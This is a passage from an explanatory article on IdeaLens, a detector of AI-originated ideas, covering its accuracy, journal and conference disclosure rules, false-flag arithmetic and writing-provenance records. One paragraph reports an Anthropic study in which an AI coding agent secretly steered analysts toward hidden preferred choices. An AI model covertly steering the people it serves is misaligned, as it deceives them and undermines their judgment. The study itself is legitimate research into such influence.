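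IdeaLens's error rate on these reviews ranges from 0.6% in Saha's collection to 12.2% in CoCoNUTS. Saha and colleagues discarded polished reviews that had grown too long, and they found that LLMs often add new criticisms when the instructions are loose. If the CoCoNUTS polishing was looser, some of the flagged reviews may contain AI ideas. The very low rate for translated reviews is consistent with this, since a translator has less room to add anything. Comparing the points in each flagged review with those in the original would test this explanation.

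#### The choice of threshold

The results so far use the same threshold for every format. The researchers also tried a separate threshold for each, again aiming for 1% false positives on human web documents. With these thresholds, IdeaLens caught 77.7% to 97.1% of the AI reviews in the table, but it also flagged 15.2% of the rewritten human reviews in Sem-Detect and 19.1% of the polished ones in CoCoNUTS.

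The most worrying result comes from 504 reviews that experts wrote for Si and colleagues' studies of research ideas. With the single threshold, IdeaLens flagged 2.6% of them, compared with 2.4% for Pangram 4 and 2.2% for ProseLens. The reviews were written after ChatGPT's release, so perhaps a dozen of the experts did use AI. With the format-specific thresholds, IdeaLens flagged 12.1%, or about 61 reviews, and undisclosed AI use is a much less convincing explanation for that many. A threshold that gives 1% false positives on web pages can evidently give a much higher rate on reviews.

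#### Do peer reviews need an outline?

When IdeaLens scored the full text of the reviews instead of outlines, it caught more of the AI ones in every collection, between 82.9% and 98.9%. The price in false positives was small:

| Human reviews reworded by AI | Flagged from outline | Flagged from full text |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, polished | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Sem-Detect, rewritten | 8.2% | 11.8% |
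| CoCoNUTS, polished | 12.2% | 12.0% |

On this evidence, a conference running IdeaLens on reviews might do better to skip the outline, which would also save money and avoid sending confidential reviews to Google.

The exception could be a reviewer who plans every point and has an AI write the sentences. In IdeaShift, when IdeaLens scored the full text of documents that an AI wrote from a person's complete outline, it flagged 54.4% of them, but only 6.8% when it scored an outline. Those documents came from web pages, not reviews, so it isn't clear how serious the problem would be for a conference.

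#### Reviews that AI wrote from notes

Saha and colleagues' reviews built from a person's key points have no correct yes-or-no label, so Rajendhran and colleagues report their average P(AI):

| Review | IdeaLens's average P(AI) |
|---|---|
| Human, polished by AI | 4.1% |
| AI, from a person's notes | 68.5% |
| AI, from the paper | 77.1% |

The reviews that LLMs wrote from notes fall between the two clear cases, as the researchers say, but almost nine-tenths of the way to the AI end. That seems reasonable, since the reviews were about four times as long as the notes and the LLMs had to supply most of the supporting detail. Pangram 4 gave these reviews an average of 89.8% and ProseLens 99.3%, about the same as each gave reviews with no human input.

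An average of 68.5% could mean that most of these reviews scored near 70%, or that about two-thirds scored near 100% and the rest near zero. The difference matters to a reviewer because, in the second case, IdeaLens would be confidently labeling some reviews "human" and others "AI" when neither label is right.

### Abstracts

For abstracts, the researchers used a collection by Jonathan Karr and colleagues, built from 289 abstracts written before 2016. LLMs either refined each abstract or generated a new one from it. IdeaLens did far better than the prose detectors, flagging 8.2% of the resulting abstracts, compared with 83.9% for ProseLens and 96.4% for Pangram 4. This is the closest published test to Vicario's situation.

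IdeaLens flagged only one of the 289 original abstracts, though, so the AI's rewriting made a false positive much more likely. An abstract contains few ideas, so if the AI drops a number or adds a sentence about broad implications, a large part of the outline changes. Nearly all of these abstracts were under 500 words, the minimum length in training. When a humanizer had also reworked the abstracts, IdeaLens flagged only 0.9% of them and Pangram 4 flagged 9.0%.

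The collection has no abstracts with AI ideas, so it gives no detection rate to compare with the 8.2%. A program that labeled every document human would get a perfect score on this collection. Some of the other collections include AI-written academic text, but Rajendhran and colleagues pool it with news, fiction and other writing in their main results.

### Research proposals

Research proposals come closest to what people usually mean by a scientific idea. Rajendhran and colleagues scored 97 proposals with AI ideas and 48 with experts' ideas, all from Si and colleagues' experiments, and labeled the prose in both groups as AI-written.

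| Detector | AI ideas flagged (of 97) | Experts' ideas flagged (of 48) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaLens | 93 | 5 | 9 |
| ProseLens | 97 | 7 | 7 |
| Pangram 4 | 97 | 6 | 6 |

IdeaLens detected 95.9% of the AI proposals, but the other two rows of the table make this result less impressive. If an AI had written all the prose, Pangram 4 should have flagged nearly all 145 proposals. It flagged only six of the experts' 48, so the AI probably left much of the experts' wording intact. In that case, the words and ideas in most of the proposals come from the same source, and a prose detector can separate the AI proposals from the experts' without analyzing the ideas.

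The test therefore doesn't show that IdeaLens is better than Pangram at recognising an AI's research idea. It's also small, so although five wrong flags out of 48 proposals is 10.4%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. A more useful test would have an AI thoroughly rewrite the experts' proposals and have people write up the AI's proposals in their own words.

### A paper built on an AI's hypothesis

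None of these tests covers papers that scientists write around an AI-generated hypothesis, method or proof, which is the case that the reporting on IdeaLens brings to mind.

Suppose an AI suggests that a common soil bacterium breaks down a certain plastic only when the bacterium is short of nitrogen. A microbiologist spends a year testing this, confirms it and writes the paper without help. The 网易 article notes that an outline of an academic article can cover the research question, methods, results and conclusions. In a 16-item outline of this paper, the AI's hypothesis might take up two items. The other 14 would cover details such as earlier studies, where the soil came from, the contamination that ruined the first batch, the measured rates and the limits of the experiment.

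The microbiologist chose the studies and designed the experiment. The measured rates came from the bacteria rather than from anyone's thinking, but the decision to report them counts as an idea under the researchers' definition. IdeaLens would probably classify the paper as human. That would be mostly right by this definition, but it would hide the AI's part in the discovery.

IdeaShift offers some indirect evidence that supporting details affect IdeaLens's verdict more than the central idea does. When the AI was given a human document's central theme but had to invent the details, IdeaLens flagged 86.1% of the resulting documents. The rate fell to 23.6% when the AI was also given the full list of points. Since a human theme did little to make those documents look human, an AI theme may do little to make a scientist's paper look AI-generated. The 50 stories that people wrote from AI plots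 don't contradict this, because their writers kept 94.1% of a complete AI outline, while the microbiologist got only a hypothesis.

A mathematics paper could be different, because an AI's proof might take up most of the outline and give IdeaLens much more AI content to work with. But a correct proof is specific at every step and doesn't overstate its result, traits that IdeaLens associates with people. None of the published tests evaluates proofs separately.

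#### The closest data

Some of the right data may already exist in Si and colleagues' follow-up study, in which 43 researchers tried out ideas and wrote papers about them. Rajendhran and colleagues label the papers written from AI ideas "mixed" and score them only by average P(AI). They give that average only in their online repository, although their paper includes the averages for peer reviews.

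Even a high average would be hard to interpret alone, since researchers writing in that period may have used AI for other parts of their papers. The natural comparison is with the papers based on experts' ideas, but the researchers' list of test documents doesn't include them. Because Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random, the two groups of papers should differ mainly in where the original idea came from. If IdeaLens gave clearly higher scores to the papers based on AI ideas, that would be decent evidence that it can detect an AI's idea after a person has tested it and written it up. If the scores were about the same, that would suggest the rest of the paper outweighs the idea in the score. Each group has fewer than 43 papers, so only a fairly large difference would show up.

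Another approach would be to score only the items that state the paper's main contribution. But IdeaLens is much less reliable on single items, and a hypothesis is often one sentence. Someone would also have to decide which items state the contribution, and a paper's own authors can disagree about that.

The IdeaLens paper shows how hard the labelling would be. In their statement on AI use, Rajendhran and colleagues disclose that coding agents wrote most of the experimental code, helped design the training runs and repeatedly gave feedback on the methods. They also used AI to brainstorm, find related work and make the text more readable, and they take responsibility for all of it. Even this unusually full disclosure doesn't settle whether the paper's ideas should count as human or mixed.

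## Using a flag as evidence under journal and conference rules

An editor who gets an IdeaLens flag on a manuscript still has to work out whether the authors broke a rule. Rajendhran and colleagues cite two policies as examples of rules that depend on who had the ideas. One comes from Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, and the other from the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. Both mainly require authors to disclose AI ideas, and neither bans them.

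### What authors have to disclose

Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* sorts uses of AI into green, amber and red. Green uses, such as polishing the language, add no new intellectual content. Amber uses may add some, and Springer Nature permits them if people oversee and verify the work and disclose what the AI did. It forbids red uses, which include generating hypotheses, analyses or conclusions with AI and "presenting them as human-derived". It also forbids having an LLM produce a study's core reasoning without disclosure.

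A scientist may therefore publish a chatbot's hypothesis after checking it and disclosing where it came from. Elsewhere on the same page, however, Springer Nature tells authors not to let AI interpret data or replace original scientific thinking. An author who disclosed that a chatbot had interpreted a result could comply with the first passage and still violate the second.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists common research tasks and sets a level of disclosure for each. Every paper must include a section on AI use, which doesn't count toward the page limit.

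| Use of AI | Springer Nature | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a hypothesis | Allowed with oversight and disclosure | Disclosure required |
| Interpreting results | Conflicting guidance | Disclosure required |
| Brainstorming or finding a research gap | Disclosure needed if it adds new intellectual content | Disclosure recommended |
| Drafting parts of the paper | Authors should declare it | Disclosure recommended |
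| Polishing the language | Allowed, and authors should declare it | Disclosure recommended |

The uses that ICLR requires authors to disclose mostly shape a paper's content, but the list doesn't exactly separate ideas from words. Authors must disclose help with translation, which is about words, but need not disclose that a chatbot found the gap in the literature that their paper fills, although many people would call that the paper's original idea. ICLR was stricter a year earlier, when its 2026 policy required authors to disclose any use of an LLM. Springer Nature has become stricter about copy editing, which authors did not have to declare under an earlier version of its guidance.

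Under both policies, a flag means little until someone compares it with what the authors declared. If they disclosed that an AI proposed the hypothesis, a correct flag only confirms their account, but if they declared that no AI did, a flag is a reason to question that declaration.

Rules for peer reviewers can depend more directly on where ideas come from. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has two reviewing policies. Under the more permissive one, described in ICML's *LLM Policy*, reviewers may have an LLM polish a review but may not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, key points or an outline. The violation is that the points came from AI, so an idea detector tests for the right thing, which Saha and colleagues found a prose detector does not. IdeaLens would still miss many violations, since it caught only about 72% of AI-written reviews.

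Springer Nature also warns that some detectors keep uploaded text and train on it, which would breach the confidentiality of an unpublished manuscript. IdeaLens normally sends the whole document to Gemini, so an editor would first have to check what Google may do with the text under its terms.

### Should it matter where an idea came from?

One argument for disclosure is about credit. ICLR based its 2026 policy on the line in its code of ethics that "all contributions to the research must be acknowledged". Credit matters because the people who hire and fund scientists use papers as evidence of what those scientists can think of. If one applicant worked out an idea over two years and another picked it from a chatbot's list of ten, a committee that doesn't know this will misjudge at least one of them.

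Disclosure also protects people whose work an AI may have drawn on. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows readers how a person and an AI wrote a text together. It notes that even a full record of an AI's suggestions can't reveal which sources the AI drew on, so a writer may unknowingly reproduce somebody else's work. In ICLR's sample disclosure, authors report that they searched the literature to check AI-generated research ideas for plagiarism. A reviewer who believes that an idea is the authors' own has less reason to ask for that search. Protecting other people's work is probably the best reason to require disclosure, because it applies however much work the authors did afterwards.

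The physicist Cao Shuiyan thinks the origin of an idea matters much less than what people do with it. Cao, who works on very small optical devices at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, was one of five researchers who described their experience with AI in *AI时代，我们需要什么样的学术规范* ("What academic norms do we need in the AI era?"), which *Guangming Daily* published in September 2026. Cao sometimes asks a chatbot what new work is still possible in a line of research, and within seconds gets five or six suggestions, such as switching to another two-dimensional material or combining polarisation with light detection.

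Some of these suggestions look inspiring but fail under analysis. The AI may have ignored a boundary condition, assumed unrealistic material properties, or proposed an effect too weak to measure. Sometimes a search turns up recent work that has done much the same thing. Even a design that works in simulation can fail when built, because of fabrication errors or poor electrical contacts. Cao concludes that AI generates suggestions, not established innovations, and that credit for originality should go to whoever made the key scientific judgements and did the substantial creative work. That person is also responsible for the result, and can't excuse an error by saying the idea came from an AI.

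Another contributor to the article, Zhou Mengran of Tsinghua University, gives an example of such judgement. A doctoral student built a model to predict the best settings for processing a magnesium-lithium alloy, and suggested testing only the two or three that scored highest. Zhou's group also tested extreme settings that scored poorly. One of the top-scoring settings produced hidden defects, while a setting outside the model's predicted range produced the group's best alloy and led to years of further research. The example illustrates that deciding what to test can be a large part of a discovery, though it is only one anecdote, and the model was predicting results rather than proposing a theory.

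Cao's argument is convincing about who should get credit for a finished experiment. It is less convincing for a mathematical proof, where an AI's contribution might need only checking, and Cao limits the claim to experience in one field. The argument also doesn't rule out disclosure, because a physicist who spends three years making an AI's suggestion work can deserve sole authorship and still be obliged to tell readers where the suggestion came from.

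Disclosure rules assume that authors know which ideas were theirs. Requarth (2026) argues in *Feels like thinking* that they may not. Developing an argument or weighing evidence involves dozens of small choices with more than one defensible answer, and an AI can influence any of them long before anyone writes a sentence.

Requarth's main example is an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic recruited analysts trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, and asked them to recommend whether a hypothetical farming programme should continue. Each worked with an AI coding agent that had secret instructions to favour one option on each of four decisions about the analysis. A typical decision is whether to measure productivity by crop yield per acre or per dollar spent. The agent could make the best case for its preferred option,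 but it could not hide data or misrepresent results. Analysts it did not influence should have disagreed with it about half the time, so the experiment can measure influence by how far the disagreement rate falls below half. Requarth thinks the findings apply to any intellectual work people do with AI.

However, an analyst could be influenced by the AI's advice about crop yields and still remember where it came from. But psychologists have long known that people sometimes mistake a remembered idea for a new one of their own, an error called cryptomnesia, and a long conversation with a chatbot gives them many chances to do this. If Requarth is right, some authors will sign false declarations in good faith. An editor who catches a false declaration would then have evidence about where the idea came from, but not that the authors lied.

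### How many flags would be wrong?

Suppose a journal runs IdeaLens on 1,000 manuscripts that an AI has polished. In 900 of them the ideas are the authors', and in 100 they are an AI's. At IdeaLens's average rates, 5.3% false positives on human ideas in AI prose and 91.1% detection of fully AI documents, the results would be:

- false flags = 900 × 5.3% ≈ 48
- true flags = 100 × 91.1% ≈ 91
- share of flags that are wrong = 48 / (48 + 91) ≈ 35%

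About a third of the flagged authors would have come up with their own ideas. If only 20 of the 1,000 manuscripts contained an AI's ideas, IdeaLens would raise about 52 false flags and 18 true ones with the same accuracy, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds of AI ideas after a flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate / false positive rate)

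With these rates, a flag multiplies the odds that a manuscript contains an AI's ideas by about 17. In the first example the odds start at 1 to 9, so even this strong evidence raises them to just under 2 to 1. The absence of a flag supports a firmer conclusion, because only about nine of the roughly 861 manuscripts that IdeaLens would not flag would contain an AI's ideas.

Nobody knows the true share of AI ideas among submitted manuscripts, and the false positive and detection rates used here are averages from other kinds of material, such as essays and peer reviews, not from complete research papers. Replacing the average with either IdeaLens's 8.2% false positive rate on AI-reworded abstracts or its 72% detection rate on AI-written peer reviews would raise the estimated share of flags that are wrong.

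Checking the authors' declarations is necessary, but it makes the remaining flags less reliable. If half of the authors who used an AI's ideas disclosed this, the journal can set aside about 46 of the 91 true flags, because those authors followed the rules. All 48 false flags remain, because those authors had no AI ideas to disclose. The journal is left with about 93 authors to question, roughly half of whom have done nothing wrong.

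These numbers support Rajendhran and colleagues' warning that a prediction alone is not conclusive evidence of AI use. They also write in their ethics statement that their work is not intended to invalidate anyone's writing, AI-assisted or not. A flag could justify asking an author a question, but a journal that rejected papers on flags alone would punish many innocent authors.

### Ideas that a person and an AI develop together

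The calculation also assumes that each manuscript's ideas come entirely from a human or entirely from an AI. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas in collaborative writing are often part human and part AI, and that a yes-or-no label doesn't suit such documents well. To train a detector that handles mixed documents, researchers would need examples in which they controlled the source of each idea. The team leaves this to future work.

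Schnell (2026) describes in detail a collaboration of this kind, which produced the paper *Who Wrote This?*. Schnell, a mathematical scientist, asked GPT-5.6 Pro whether anyone could ever be sure that an AI had written an essay, and suggested a link to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person. The model connected the question to statistical decision theory, proposed structures, found candidate literature and drafted some passages. Schnell chose the problem and the examples, rejected claims that seemed wrong, corrected mathematical and conceptual errors and rewrote most of the sections.

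The paper's central result comes from statistical decision theory, so a good part of the main idea came from the model. Schnell supplied the question and judged that the answer was sound. IdeaLens would have to label the whole thing either human or AI, and both labels would be misleading. ICLR's categories work better here because an author can disclose that an AI helped develop the conceptual framework.

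Even a complete transcript might not settle who deserves credit for a point. While writing a paper with an AI agent, Florian Krebs, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, told it that its suggestions often "lead me to other angles or ideas". The idea that ends up in the paper then differs from the agent's suggestion, but Krebs might never have had it without that suggestion.

### What a text alone can reveal

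Schnell's mathematical argument concerns what any detector could achieve, however good it was. Imagine that two processes produce texts, one human and one AI, and that the detector knows exactly how likely each process is to produce any given text *x*. Call these probabilities P_H(x) and P_A(x). If the two sources are equally common, the best the detector can do is to choose the one more likely to have produced the text. It is then wrong whenever the text came from the less likely source, so its average error is:

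lowest possible error = ½ × sum over all texts of min{P_H(x), P_A(x)} = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the *total variation distance* between the two processes. It is 0 if they produce every text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both. Schnell writes about who produced a text, but the same reasoning applies to who had the ideas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector can only tell whether a paper is specific, average or vague:

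| Kind of paper | Share of papers with human ideas | Share of papers with AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 10% |
| Average | 30% | 30% |
| Vague | 10% | 60% |

The smaller numbers in each row add up to 50%, so TV is 0.5 and the lowest possible error is 25%. The detector should label specific papers "human" and vague ones "AI". For average papers, either label is equally likely to be right. No amount of training would lower the error further unless the detector had more information about each paper.

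The formula allows for accurate detection when TV is high. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains that a detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. In the IdeaShift test, IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents that an AI wrote from only a topic and 6.8% of those that it wrote from a person's complete outline. Because of this gap of 88.1 percentage points, TV for those two groups is probably at least about 0.88, and an ideal detector would have an average error of at most about 6%. That kind of text clearly retains a good deal of information about the source of its ideas.

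An AI-generated idea may leave no detectable trace in a research paper. A microbiologist might test an AI's hypothesis about a soil bacterium that breaks down plastic, while a colleague thinks of the same hypothesis unaided, runs the same experiment and writes much the same paper. If the two routes lead to the same papers with the same probabilities, the total variation distance (TV) between them is zero and no detector can tell them apart. Only empirical work can show how close real cases come to this.

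Schnell adds that there is no single human writing process to use as a comparison. Schoolchildren, novelists and scientists working in a second language all write differently, and so do different AI models. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors. Another group, which built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test, reported almost perfect results and found no bias against non-native writers. These were older prose detectors, but IdeaLens's error rate also depends on both the detector and the population it was tested on, so a journal can't assume that the 5.3% applies to its own authors.

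An editor also has to justify going from a detector score to an accusation. Schnell breaks this reasoning into four steps: the text resembles AI output, an AI probably produced it, this author used AI, and the author broke a rule. Each step needs evidence beyond the one before, and a detector can help with the first two at most. For the other two, Schnell recommends recording the work as it happens or questioning the author.

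### Records of the writing process

Krebs has tried to build the first kind of evidence into a paper. The project, F(AI)²R, combines eight existing practices in a ten-stage system of AI agents that write and audit the manuscript. Krebs also keeps a public log, *User contributions*, of what the human author did. Each entry has one of seven types, such as a structural decision, a correction of an AI error or a request for new content, and lists the files that changed as a result.

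On 7 May 2026, for example, Krebs proposed that senior researchers who remember how and why people used to do things have a responsibility to build bridges to what was once unthinkable. The log records who made the proposal and when, the paragraph in the conclusion that came out of it, and the reference added to support it. No detector could supply this information, because a flag on the finished paper would apply to the document as a whole.

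The weakness of such a log is that readers have to trust whoever kept it. Krebs's project reconstructed the earliest entries from other records, and did not keep full transcripts until Krebs asked for them, although its rules had required them from the start. The matching log of the AI's contributions was still "forthcoming". Many entries refer to Krebs as "the user", so an AI apparently wrote much of the account of who did what.

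The project lets outsiders check some of this by running its own queries on its data. F(AI)²R's *Provenance verification* (2026), which an AI agent wrote under Krebs's direction, argues that a record "no one can challenge is decoration". One such check had exposed eight claims with no link to the activity that produced them. But the queries test only whether the record is complete and consistent, not whether it is true. If Krebs had got the point about senior researchers from a different chatbot and typed it in, the log would look the same.

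Digital fingerprints have the same limit. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research results, comes with an archive of the tools' raw outputs, a log of events and a list of fingerprints that would reveal any change made to the files after archiving. The fingerprints can't prove that nobody left anything out before then.

DraftMarks collects its evidence automatically, which leaves less room for selective memory. With the writer's permission, it logs every keystroke in the document. It treats text it can match to keystrokes as human-written and all other text, including anything pasted from another program, as AI-generated. It displays this history inside the finished text using images drawn from writing with pencil and paper. Masking tape covers new content from an AI, smudges mark passages where the AI only changed the tone, and eraser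 crumbs open to show the writer's prompts.

The distinction between new content and changes of tone is the useful part for journals, and it is close to Springer Nature's line between amber and green. One of the seven academic reviewers Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed didn't mind AI in the writing but said "I care about AI in the idea phase". Studying the marks seemed like extra work to the same reviewer, so the version for reviewers shows little besides new AI content and how many attempts it took.

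However, keystrokes are evidence of who typed the words. DraftMarks would mark a chatbot's hypothesis as human text if a scientist read it on a phone and typed it into the manuscript, and would mark a paragraph pasted from the scientist's old notebook file as AI. It can identify the source of an idea only when the conversation about that idea took place in a tool it was recording.

People can also misread a good record. Siddiqui and colleagues gave 70 people who write for work a 600-word essay that someone had written with ChatGPT, then asked them seven questions about the essay and how it was written. The 35 who used DraftMarks averaged 4.29 correct answers. The other 35 had the chat log beside the essay, with the AI's sentences highlighted, and averaged 2.86. On one question, 18 DraftMarks users were right, compared with one person in the chat log group. Yet the chat log group rated their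 confidence in their assessment at 5.27 out of 7, not far below the DraftMarks group's 5.81. An editor who demands chat logs from an author may therefore be confident but mistaken about how the work was written.

ICLR nevertheless asks peer reviewers for something similar. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit a review to also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the LLM. The original assessment is probably more useful than the exchanges, because an editor can check whether it already contained a criticism made in the final review. However, a reviewer could have used another chatbot to produce the original assessment.

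Questioning the author avoids the problem of incomplete records. Schnell suggests asking why the author chose a particular example, where a claim came from, or what would follow if an assumption changed, and basing each new question on the last answer. The answers may show whether an author understands the argument well enough to defend and extend it, though nerves or a lack of fluency could make a capable author look bad. They are weaker evidence of where the idea came from, since someone who has spent a year testing an AI's hypothesis should be able to answer every question about it. An editor who agrees with Cao would accept that level of understanding as enough.
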